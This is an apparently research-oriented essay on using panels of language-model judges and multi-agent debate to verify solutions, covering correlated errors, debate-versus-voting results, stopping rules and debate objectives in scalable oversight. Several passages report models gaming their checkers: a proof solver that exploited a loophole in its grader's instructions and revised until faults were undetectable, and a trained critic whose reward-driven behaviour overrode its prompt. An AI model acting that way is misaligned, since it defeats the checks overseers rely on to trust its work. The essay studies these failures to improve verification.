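With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but the panel visibly splits in 61% of them. Both probabilities approach 100% as the panel grows. A split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority if the advisers' accuracy is below 80%. At 70% accuracy, this happens once there are 14 advisers, and at 60%, once there are six.

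A divided vote does not prove that voting has failed, but the majority is less reliable when the margin is narrow. With 14 advisers who are each 70% accurate, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

Too little disagreement can also be a warning. By the same formula, five independent judges, each with the same rates as AEGIS-D's single judge, would split three to two on 22% of wrong answers and 62% of correct ones. If a real panel splits much less often, even after allowing for differences in difficulty, its members probably share errors. Sasahara and colleagues call this a "dissent deficit". The deficit doesn't show which side is right, since a panel that is usually wrong splits as often as one that is usually right. In a debate, the test applies only to votes recorded before the agents read each other's arguments, because the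 exchange can produce agreement.

### When judges make the same mistakes

If five judges always vote the same way, either all of them approve or none do, so any threshold from one to five approvals gives the same result as a single judge. Five copies of the AEGIS-D single judge would accept 18% of wrong answers and 52% of correct ones, exactly as one does, while using five times the compute. Li and Hai prove that any k-of-n panel of fixed size approaches this result as the correlation between its members approaches 1.

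Judges' errors on real panels are partly correlated. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple model in which judges' errors are usually independent, but the judges occasionally enter a "shared failure" state that changes every judge's error rate.

For example, suppose one wrong answer in ten contains a mistake that the judges' shared underlying model tends to overlook. Each judge accepts these answers 90% of the time and other wrong answers 10% of the time. A single judge still accepts 18% of wrong answers overall, but a three-of-five panel accepts 10.7%, compared with 4.4% if the judges' errors were independent. With nine judges and a majority rule, the figure is 10.1%. Adding more judges brings it closer to 10% but never below, because the panel accepts nearly all the answers that contain the overlooked mistake.

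A unanimous vote loses even more of its value as evidence. Five independent judges would all accept a wrong answer 0.02% of the time, but the five in this example do so 5.9% of the time.

### How correlated are different models?

The correlation between any two judges' errors in that example is 0.39. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the same average correlation in a real panel of nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority label from a hundred people as the correct answer for each item.

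Kohli converted the correlation into a number of independent votes using a formula from survey statistics, n/(1 + (n − 1)φ), where n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges with φ = 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges at the same φ can't raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The same shortfall appeared on three sets of language questions and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses:

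| Dataset | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Choosing the best judge requires known answers, so someone without them can't replace the panel with that judge. Some apparent errors on the language questions may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. This can't explain the whole result, because RewardBench has definite answers and the nine judges were worth only about two independent votes there too.

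Using models from different developers helped very little. On MNLI, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different developers, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the overall average correlation to 0.46. Excluding one method with unstable results, more sophisticated voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted for independent judges.

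Li and Hai's experiment is closer to checking solutions. Their 28 models judged 400 worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, along with factual claims, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Half of the worked solutions contained a planted arithmetic error. Li and Hai estimated latent correlation, the correlation between the hidden scores assumed to lie behind each yes-or-no vote. This is usually higher than the correlation between the votes, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Kohli's.

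When the same model judged the same item several times, the median latent correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three votes made almost no difference. Between open-weight models from different families, the average latent correlation was about 0.6. By Li and Hai's formula, if every judge is right 80% of the time and the latent correlation is 0.6, even a panel of unlimited size would be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one judge. Their models had to answer in a single word, without reasoning first, so repeated votes from a reasoning judge may vary more.

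Averages over pairs can also understate how often a whole panel fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced a correct answer to those problems. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. The count is small, and these models were solving problems rather than checking solutions.

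Several other studies found the same pattern:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a set of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
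- *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports a gain of about one percentage point from combining three models that were each right about 82% of the time. Independence would predict about nine.

Models can differ even less in their verdicts than in their multiple-choice answers. There are only two possible verdicts, so two judges who are both wrong about the same candidate must return the same one.

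Today's models make fewer mistakes than most of the models in these studies, but their remaining mistakes may be no more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when the models came from different developers.

### A three-role panel on six benchmarks

*More Debate, Same Evidence* shows how correlated errors and the order of the rules can work against each other. In its fact-checking panel, a sceptic looks for contradictions and gaps, an advocate accepts paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checks that the evidence covers every part of the claim. All three run on the same model. They judge separately, read one another's arguments and judge again. A program then applies these rules in order:

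1. If a structural check already settles the case, return that verdict.
2. If at least two agents find the claim supported, accept it.
3. If at least two find it unsupported, reject it.
4. If the input can't be judged, report that.
5. If the vote is split and the sceptic objects, reject the claim.
6. Otherwise, abstain.

The majority rules apply before the sceptic's veto. Three yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, so the veto can matter only when at least one agent answers neither yes nor no.

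The advocate and the domain expert made very similar mistakes, and together they could always outvote the sceptic, whose judgment was the most independent of the three. Across all the data, the correlation between the advocate's and the domain expert's errors was 0.86, compared with 0.52 between the advocate's and the sceptic's. On one benchmark, WiCE, these correlations were 0.93 and 0.29. By the formula Kohli used, the three agents were worth about 1.3 independent votes overall.

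The panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 percentage points above a single agent's on VitaminC, a test of claims about Wikipedia, to 4.4 points below it on SciFact, a test of scientific claims. Of the six benchmarks, two showed a reliable gain, one showed a reliable loss, and three were inconclusive. Because the panel and the single agent used different models, these differences can't be attributed to debate alone. Against a single reasoning model on VitaminC, the panel's 8.5-point gain became a 1.3-point loss.

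Evidence from within the panel is more informative because it doesn't depend on that comparison. Second-round arguments mostly repeated the first round. Their median semantic distance from everything said in that round was 0.07, where 0 means no new content.

Rewriting the agents' instructions had limited success too. Of 120 test items, the panel got 49 wrong under the original instructions and all seven alternatives. In 40 of these, it rejected a claim that the evidence supported. The best rewrite raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2% by fixing seven items, on all of which the original panel had abstained. The new wording made the agents more willing to decide, much as a different threshold might have. This gain is uncertain because repeated runs of the original panel varied by about three percentage points.

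Later rounds may add more in mathematics, where agents aren't limited to a fixed set of evidence.

### Errors shared by the solver and the checker

A judge can also share errors with the model that wrote the solution, and it then tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake.

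Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, measured how much more often 18 models failed together than the difficulty of the questions would predict. The more a judge's failures matched those of the solver, the model it was judging, the more it tended to approve the solver's wrong answers, with a correlation of about 0.5. Giving less weight to judges that shared errors with the solver or with other judges raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a majority vote, but measuring the shared errors requires a set of questions with known answers.

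The problem can get worse when a solver revises its work in response to a checker. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe systems in which one copy of a model writes a proof, another grades it, and the first revises it to address the criticism. Sometimes this leads to a correct proof, but sometimes it settles on a wrong one that the grader rates as essentially correct. The researchers call this outcome a "cognitive well".

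One earlier system attempted 30 olympiad-style proof problems. For 28 of them, it produced a solution that its own grader gave a perfect score in five separate calls. Most of these solutions were completely wrong, according to a grader with access to a human-written solution. If the five calls had been independent, and each had an 18% chance of passing a wrong proof, all five would have passed it only 0.02% of the time.

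Correlation between the five grades is only part of the explanation. The solver had revised its proof until the grader found no more faults, which favours proofs whose faults the grader can't detect. Dang and colleagues also found that the solver was exploiting a loophole in the grader's instructions. Repeating the grading five times couldn't correct either problem. A debate verifier could fail in the same way if a solver kept revising its work in response to the panel's objections.

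When progress on a proof stalls, one system extracts an unproved intermediate claim and gives it to fresh copies of the model as a separate problem. Some copies try to prove the claim and others try to prove its negation, without seeing the argument that made it look plausible. If they prove the negation, the system reports to the solver that its approach relies on a false claim. A finished proof also needs perfect scores in three separate gradings.

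With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, human experts scored the new system more than twice as high as the earlier one on the same 30 problems. The two systems differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extracting claims. Fresh copies of the model can avoid being misled by a persuasive but mistaken argument, but they still share any misconception the model learned in training.

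## Whether exchanging arguments adds anything to a vote

After several agents have assessed a solution separately, a system can decide by counting their verdicts. Letting the agents read one another's arguments takes more computation, so it is worth doing only if the verdict after the exchange is right more often than the initial vote. The AEGIS-D results do not establish whether it is.

### If agents only count opinions

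Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that under certain conditions discussion does not change an agent's expected accuracy. They model each agent as an urn of balls, each labeled with a possible answer. The more balls an answer has, the more likely the agent is to give it. In each round, the agent sees everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one matching ball for each.

Suppose five agents judge a solution, and each starts with six balls for the right verdict and four for the wrong one, so each is right with probability 60%. On average, three of the five give the right verdict in the first round. An agent that sees three right verdicts and two wrong ones adds a matching ball for each, which keeps its chance of being right next time at 9/15, or 60%. Four right verdicts would raise that chance to 10/15, or 67%, and two would lower it to 8/15, or 53%. Averaged over all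 possible first rounds, the chance stays at 60%.

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. If pₜ is the agent's probability of being right after round t, then:

E[pₜ₊₁ | everything up to round t] = pₜ

The theorem requires that the agents whose answers a given agent sees are, on average, as likely to be right as that agent. Identical agents that all see one another's answers meet this condition.

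In the example, the discussion even makes the vote slightly worse. Before it, the majority of five independent agents is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right only 67.5% of the time. All five have now seen the same first-round answers, so if most of those answers are wrong, the agents are more likely to be wrong together.

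Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a small model. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, a vote 76.9%, and the best of nine debate set-ups 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. The average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. On professional medicine questions, however, all nine debate set-ups with Qwen beat the vote by one to two points. Much of debate's overall deficit with Qwen came from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and debate between 43% and 84%.

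The model leaves out what the agents say, so an agent adds one ball for a verdict whether it comes with a decisive counterexample or is a guess. In the earlier minimisation problem, the algebra agent changed its assessment because it solved a cubic equation, and nothing in the urn corresponds to that. The theorem therefore leaves open whether discussion can be useful, but it shows that a useful discussion needs something that moves agents towards the truth more readily than away from it.

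To find out how much such a bias could help, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning correct answers. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%. They also tried two methods that need no answer key. In one, agents who agreed with the majority kept their answers. In the other, each agent adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both improved on ordinary debate, but their averages did not quite reach the 76.9% of a plain vote.

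### Why similar agents settle on the majority view

Agents that do read one another's reasoning can still end up following the majority. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, assume that an agent forms an interpretation of the problem from the question and from everyone's responses. By Bayes' rule, the weight it gives to an interpretation θ is:

weight of θ ∝ P(θ) × P(question | θ) × P(response 1 | θ) × … × P(response n | θ)

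The formula multiplies one factor for the question by one for each response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question favours the correct interpretation by 20 to 1, but each response from the majority is twice as likely under a mistaken one. Four such responses favour the mistake by 16 to 1, which isn't enough to outweigh the question, but a fifth raises this to 32 to 1, which is enough. The formula treats the five responses as independent, even if they all come from copies of one model making the same error and so contain hardly more evidence than one response.

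Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round changes the favoured interpretation approaches zero. They also prove that when enough responses share an interpretation, that interpretation alone determines what an agent says next. These results concern very large groups, so they don't establish how strongly five agents would influence one another.

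Under a third theorem, the group's expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception. By the paper's definition, a model has a misconception if it rates a mistaken interpretation as a better fit than the correct one for more than half of the problems of some kind.

Estornell and Liu gave models eleven earlier responses and varied how many backed a randomly chosen answer. The more responses backed it, the more likely the models were to repeat it. They then tried three remedies together: showing agents only the responses that differed most, favouring responses relevant to the question, and having a model list and correct the errors in each response. With six copies of GPT-3.5, accuracy on high-school exam questions rose from 74% with ordinary debate to 79% with the remedies. Their main comparison doesn't include a plain vote, so it can't show whether the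 improved debate was better than voting.

The first two remedies would also be hard to use for checking mathematics. They measure similarity with sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, and any two calculations have similar embeddings.

### What a discussion has to recover

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, accept the martingale result as a special case but argue that real debates can do better than a vote. For this to happen, at least one agent must have the correct answer when the vote misses it, and the evidence for that answer must persuade the other agents.

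They divide problems into three groups according to the agents' initial answers, and calculate the gain over voting as:

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

- H is the share of problems where the vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, and R is the fraction of these that the discussion recovers.
- N is the share where no agent is right, and I is the fraction that become correct anyway.
- V is the share where the vote is already right, and L is the fraction that the discussion damages.

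The formula is exact, because it only counts what changed. Suppose that a panel attempts 100 problems:

| Before the discussion | Problems | Effect of the discussion | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vote is wrong, but a minority is right | 12 | Half recovered | +6.0 |
| No agent is right | 18 | 5% newly correct | +0.9 |
| The vote is right | 70 | 5% damaged | −3.5 |
| Total | 100 | | +3.4 |

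If the discussion turns 10% of the vote's correct answers into wrong ones, it loses 7 correct answers instead of 3.5, for a net change of −0.1. Discussion can therefore fix half of the problems where a correct minority was outvoted and still slightly reduce the number of correct answers, because correct majorities are far more common than correct minorities.

Zhao and colleagues measured these rates for four agents running on Qwen3-4B, another small model. Averaged over five sets of questions, ordinary debate reached the right answer in 53% of the cases where only a minority of agents had started with it, and in 10% of the cases where none had. It also changed 5% of the vote's correct answers to wrong ones. The gain over the vote was 2.3 percentage points.

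One of their tests shows why a large gain doesn't always mean a better system. They made many slightly altered versions of Qwen3-4B by adding random noise to its weights, and picked two groups of four by different methods. Both groups answered the same 300 questions:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by initial vote | 217 | 226 |
| Vote wrong, minority right | 35 | 25 |
| Recovered | 16 | 12 |
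| Newly correct | 2 | 1 |
| Damaged | 6 | 9 |
| Correct after debate | 229 | 230 |

Debate gained twelve answers for group A and only four for group B, but group B finished one ahead because its initial vote was better.

Part of a gain can also come from how a system chooses among the final answers. Zhao and colleagues used a vote, with a model to break ties, so they applied the same procedure to the answers from every round. It scored 76.5% on the initial answers, 78.3% after two rounds of discussion, and 78.5% after three. The discussion therefore added about two points that the tie-breaker can't explain.

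Those two points required extra model calls, which could have produced more answers for a larger vote. In a separate comparison with a similar budget, debate averaged 74.8% and a vote among 20 answers averaged 71.6%. Most of that difference came from a single subject with 60 questions, where debate scored 50% and the vote scored 30%. Without this subject, debate's lead was less than one point.

### Whether agents respond to the evidence

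A gain over voting doesn't show why agents changed their answers. To test whether the content of an argument matters, Zhao and colleagues took correct and wrong arguments from earlier debates, removed every mention of the answer and matched the arguments in length. They then measured how likely a model was to choose the correct answer after being given each kind of argument.

Correct reasoning helped more than wrong reasoning in all four combinations of model and question set. For OLMo-3-7B, the difference amounted to multiplying the odds of the correct answer by seven to eight, and for Qwen3-4B it was larger. Correct reasoning also helped more than wrong reasoning hurt. This is direct evidence against the assumption that agents only count opinions, at least for these models on multiple-choice questions.

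In another test, agents read three messages that supported the correct answer, and their average accuracy rose from 33% to 66%. This is weaker evidence, since an agent that simply followed its peers would improve too.

According to Zhao and colleagues, a correct minority should win when its evidence outweighs the majority's lead in votes plus any initial preference the model has for the wrong answer. One correct argument moved an agent about as much as two short messages that merely endorsed the correct answer on graduate-level science questions, and more than three such messages on a broader exam. A lone agent with a good argument can therefore overcome a small majority, but may not overcome a large one.

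### The same calculation for a yes-or-no verdict

A panel answering an open question can fail because no agent thinks of the correct answer. When the verdict is yes or no, the correct one is missing only if every agent gives the same wrong verdict, so for such verdicts the middle row of the table contains only unanimous mistakes. In every other case where the majority is wrong, at least one agent disagrees with it.

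In the earlier example of five independent judges, each with the error rates of AEGIS-D's single judge, discussion has far more room to reduce false rejections than false acceptances. The majority accepts only 4.4% of wrong answers. Correcting half of these errors would gain 2.2 percentage points, but overturning just 2.3% of the correct rejections would cancel that gain. Out of every 100 correct answers, the majority rejects 46, and in 44 of those cases at least one judge is right. Recovering half of those 44 would gain 22 points.

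But when judges share errors, there may be no dissenter to start an argument. In the earlier example, where one wrong answer in ten contained a mistake that the judges tended to overlook, a majority accepted 10.7% of wrong answers and all five judges accepted 5.9%, so more than half of the false acceptances were unanimous.

Even a dissenter with the right verdict may have no evidence for it. With only two possible verdicts, an agent can be right by guessing, and a guess gives the others no reason to change their verdicts. The calculation still counts this agent as a correct minority, so it tends to overstate what an exchange of arguments could recover. AEGIS-D's third option, "insufficient", should make such guesses rarer, but it also means that every agent can choose "insufficient", leaving no one on the panel with the right verdict.

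### Debate compared with a second look

A discussion gives each agent another chance to think and also shows it what others wrote. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated these effects. Ten copies of a model answered each problem over three rounds, and a vote decided the result. In one version, each agent read the answers and shortened arguments of the other nine. In another, it saw only its own previous answer and a request to revise it. In a third, it read arguments about unrelated problems.

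The two tests were GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and formal logic.

| Test | Model | Peer debate | Own answer only | Unrelated arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
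| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

In all six cases, agents did better with only their own answer than with their peers' arguments. Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. The differences for Llama were not statistically significant, and five of the six cases used only 100 problems, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

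How much debate seems to help depends heavily on the baseline. On GSM-Hard, debate appears to more than double the 25.6% accuracy of a single Qwen agent answering once, but agents that revised their work alone improved even more. Comparing debate with a single answer therefore doesn't show whether exchanging arguments helps, and the single-judge baseline in the AEGIS-D test has the same weakness.

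Reading their peers' arguments made some agents worse, but not all. In Qwen's debates on GSM-Hard, agents abandoned 6.9% of their correct answers and corrected 18.8% of their wrong ones, but they also made progress without their peers. On the same problems, Ministral's agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers and corrected 10.7% of their wrong ones. For 53% of the problems, at least one of the ten Ministral agents had the correct answer, but the vote was right on only 20.7%.

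Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the failure to conformity. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time. This figure doesn't separate conformity from persuasion, because it includes agents who moved to a correct answer for a good reason. On GSM-Hard, the rate was nearly as high when agents saw two peers (69.4%) as when they saw nine (73.4%).

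### Correct agents that change their minds

Mixing models of different ability doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They compared each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of debate on questions about common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics.

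Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. In the worst case, the accuracy of a group with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28% on general knowledge. In mathematics, six groups improved and four got worse. A group with one agent of each kind gained 5.6 points on general knowledge, so a mixed group can benefit. Many of the other changes were a point or two, which is within the uncertainty of the test.

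Overall, agents switched from correct to wrong answers more often than from wrong to correct ones. This could partly reflect how many answers were correct to begin with, since an agent that is usually right has more correct answers to switch away from. A clearer sign of social pressure is that agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent agreed with it. A discussion needs those agents to keep their answers if it is to overturn a wrong majority.

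Wynn and colleagues tried to counter this by telling agents to maximise a payoff that they would receive only for correct answers. Harmful switches didn't fall noticeably, and in many cases they increased. Telling an agent to care about correctness gives it no new way to identify the correct argument.

The new checks that AEGIS-D requires can provide such a means, but its agents also see the current vote tally, which shows how popular a verdict is but gives no reason to believe it. A useful test would hide the tally and keep the objections.

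### Panels that judge instead of solving

These experiments are weak evidence of how a modern debate verifier would perform. Most used models with four to eight billion parameters, which are far less capable than the GPT-5.2 agents in AEGIS-D, and nearly all asked the agents to produce answers rather than judge them. Choi and colleagues included one judging task, choosing the better of two responses, but every method scored between 44% and 54%, so we can learn little from it.

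Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, tested debate on tasks closer to verification, including comparing responses and assessing factual claims. Each panel had seven judges, all running on the same model. After up to ten rounds of debate, accuracy was higher than with an initial vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lower in six and equal in one.

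With debate, the strongest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved on all six sets of tasks, by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points. Results for the smaller models were mixed. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, lost 7.8 points on one set and gained 2.3 on another. This fits the idea that debate helps when agents can recognise a good argument, though one model isn't enough to establish a trend. Debate also used many more model calls than the vote.

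Hu and colleagues offer a proof that debate beats voting. Their result differs from the other theorems because they assume that at least one initial response follows the correct interpretation, and that every agent finds that the question fits that interpretation better than any other. The second assumption excludes the misconceptions that Estornell and Liu study. Whether debate helps on a given problem therefore depends largely on whether the agents share a misconception about it, which a panel can't discover by checking whether its members agree.

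### When to stop

More rounds of debate often add little. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy levelled off after two or three rounds, and the fact-checking panel in *More Debate, Same Evidence* mostly repeated its first-round arguments in the second. The simplest stopping rules end the debate after a fixed number of rounds or when everyone agrees, and AEGIS-D combines the two.

Hu and colleagues propose stopping the debate when the panel's results become stable across a whole set of tasks. After each round, they count how many of the seven judges are right on each item and fit a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions to these counts. A beta-binomial distribution describes the number of successes when the success rate itself varies, and a mixture of two can fit a panel that is nearly all right on some items and nearly all wrong on others.

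The next step compares the fitted distribution of judges' accuracy with the one from the previous round. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves:

Dₜ = max |Fₜ(x) − Fₜ₋₁(x)|

Here Fₜ(x) is the estimated probability, after round t, that a judge's accuracy is at most x. If the probability of an accuracy of 50% or less is 0.40 after one round and 0.37 after the next, the gap at that point is 0.03. The debate stops once the largest gap at any x has stayed below 0.05 for two consecutive rounds. Requiring two rounds helps prevent the debate from stopping when the gap shrinks only temporarily. On one set of tasks, Gemini's largest gap fell below the threshold by the third round, rose again, and settled only from the sixth.

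With this rule, the debates stopped after two to eight rounds. Compared with running all ten, the largest loss of accuracy was 1.03 percentage points, and every other loss was below 0.7.

The rule, as Hu and colleagues describe it, needs reference answers because it counts correct decisions. A developer could use labelled problems to choose the number of rounds in advance, or apply the same test to the number of judges who approve each solution. The second option needs no labels, but it would require its own evaluation.

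Stable votes can also be wrong. On JudgeBench, one of the sets of paired responses, most panels had either all seven judges right or all seven wrong by the second round, and the stopping rule ends the debate in both cases. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar loss of disagreement over five rounds, with the share of unanimous groups rising from 66% to 96% and the share with at least one correct agent falling from 84% to 79%. A system that saves the first-round assessments can at least identify cases where agents began divided and ended unanimous, and send some of those cases to an expert.

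## What the debaters are told to aim for

A system can instruct debaters to win for an assigned side, to reach agreement, or to give the judge true information that it lacks. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, compare the three. In November 2026 they revised the paper under the title *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*

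In competitive debate, each debater defends a different answer before a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, such as Du and colleagues' method, the debaters try to agree on an answer. In collaborative debate, which Chen and colleagues propose, each debater tries to supply what the other has missed, and a judge then decides.

### How a message changes the judge's belief

Chen and colleagues start with an ideal judge that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Before the debate, the judge has seen both debaters' initial answers and reasoning, written X₀. Each debater then sends a message, m_A or m_B, and the judge's log-odds that the solution is wrong become:

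log-odds after = log-odds before + log [P(m_A | wrong, X₀) / P(m_A | correct, X₀)] + log [P(m_B | wrong, X₀) / P(m_B | correct, X₀)]

A message is evidence about a solution only to the extent that its probability depends on whether the solution is correct. Suppose the judge thinks a solution is 60% likely to be wrong, which is odds of 3 to 2. A critic then raises an objection that is four times as likely to come up when a solution is wrong as when it is correct. The odds become 12 to 2, or about 86%. If the critic would raise the same objection equally often against a correct solution, the judge's belief stays at 60%, however forceful the wording.

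A critic's silence can also be evidence that a solution is correct. Suppose 60% of solutions are wrong, and the critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones. When it doesn't object, the probability that the solution is wrong falls from 60% to 27%. A judge that follows this critic errs 20% of the time, compared with 40% for a judge that calls every solution wrong.

### When competing debaters tell the judge nothing

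In the competitive version of the model, a debater's payoff is the probability that the judge chooses its side. This gives a critic, which argues that a solution is wrong, a reason to object even when the solution is correct. If the critic always objects, its objections carry no information, so the judge should ignore them. The critic then gains nothing by becoming more selective. Neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so this is an equilibrium, which economists call a babbling equilibrium. In the example, the judge's error rate returns to 40%.

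Chen and colleagues prove that the judge's error rate is the same under competitive debate as with no debate. It can't be higher because the judge can always ignore the debaters' messages, and they argue that it can't be lower because debaters with no limits on their abilities will argue equally well for true and false answers.

This second step describes the worst case for competition. A game can have several equilibria, and under the definitions used, the ranking compares the competitive equilibrium with the most errors to the collaborative equilibrium with the fewest.

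Babbling is also a poor prediction because, as *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) points out, revealing nothing is always an equilibrium when messages don't directly affect payoffs, even if the speaker and the listener want the same thing. The collaborative debaters avoid it only because the model defines their payoff as the amount of information their messages contain about the truth, which assumes the helpfulness that a real system would have to produce.

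Whether opponents babble, meaning that they send reports unrelated to the truth, depends on the penalty for lying. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) analyses two senders with opposite biases who report to a decision maker. If lying carries no penalty, they can babble, and even their most informative equilibrium leaves some of the truth hidden. If bigger lies carry bigger penalties, babbling is impossible. A sender that expected to be ignored would have no reason to incur a penalty by lying and would tell the truth, so the decision maker would be wrong to ignore it. If the decision maker can verify every claim, it learns the whole truth.

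Mathematical objections are often close to this last case. In the earlier minimisation problem, the objection was that x² + 16/x never equals 12 when x is at least 3. Unless the judge can confirm this itself by factoring a cubic, it has to rely on how convincing the debaters sound.

### What consensus leaves out

Consensus-seeking debaters try to maximise the probability that they agree. Chen and colleagues model this as a filter that keeps only the points both debaters accept. Discarding messages can't add information, so an ideal judge does no better with the filtered discussion than with the full one, and does worse if the discarded disagreements contained evidence about the answer. If the boundary agent in the minimisation problem had dropped its objection to reach agreement, a judge would have seen only the algebra, which was correct.

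Debaters can reach a real consensus without dropping the objection. In that example, the algebra agent solved the cubic and came to accept the objection. The theorem also assumes the messages are the same under both goals, though debaters who want to agree may write different ones.

The experiments support the worry. When two agents started with different verdicts, consensus-seeking debate settled on one of them largely regardless of which was right. Models may be inclined to agree even when they aren't told to. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) cites earlier work that found models often agree too soon because their training favours agreeableness.

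### A prompt is not a goal

In the theory, the debaters maximise their payoffs. In the experiments, Chen and colleagues only gave the models different prompts, and these differed in other ways besides the goal.

The collaborative prompt still gives each debater an answer to defend, but the stated goal is "collaborative truth-seeking with adversarial robustness". Each debater must propose two to four tests that could settle the question and apply them to both sides. It must then state its opponent's strongest correct point, one way its own argument could fail, and how confident it is. Some of these instructions might also improve a competitive debate.

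The protocols also differ in when they hold a debate. The collaborative protocol skips it when both models start with the same verdict, which happened on about 60% to 75% of items, depending on the pair. The competitive protocol debates every item, so one model may have to argue against the verdict both gave. Competitive debate improved when Chen and colleagues let it skip the items where the models agreed, but it still scored below collaborative debate for every pair, even when the collaborative debaters had to debate every item.

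A debater may not pursue the goal stated in its prompt, because training can override the prompt. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a Gemini model trained both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions before a weaker judge. The critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws, and another told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way under both prompts. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did.

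### Finding errors in model responses

The main experiments use ReaLMistake, a benchmark that Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*. It contains 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B to three tasks:

- writing and solving a mathematics word problem that meets a list of requirements
- checking whether a piece of evidence supports every part of a claim
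- deciding whether a factual question is answerable or contains a mistake

Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labelled the responses, spending about six minutes on each. The detector has to determine whether a response contains any error, which was hard for the models of 2024. GPT-4 found only 7% of the errors in its own fact-checking responses, although every response it flagged did contain an error.

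Chen and colleagues paired GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Small and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in six combinations. The first debater's model was also the judge. All four models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

They first estimated how much pairs of models could gain from an ideal judge that always chose correctly when the two disagreed. Such a judge could remove more than 30% of errors when GPT-4 was paired with Llama 2, but few or none when Llama 2 was paired with Llama 3.1. Even the larger figure is less promising than it sounds, because when two models disagree on a yes-or-no verdict, one must be right, even if it guessed. Pairing a model with a coin toss would let an ideal judge remove half of the model's errors.

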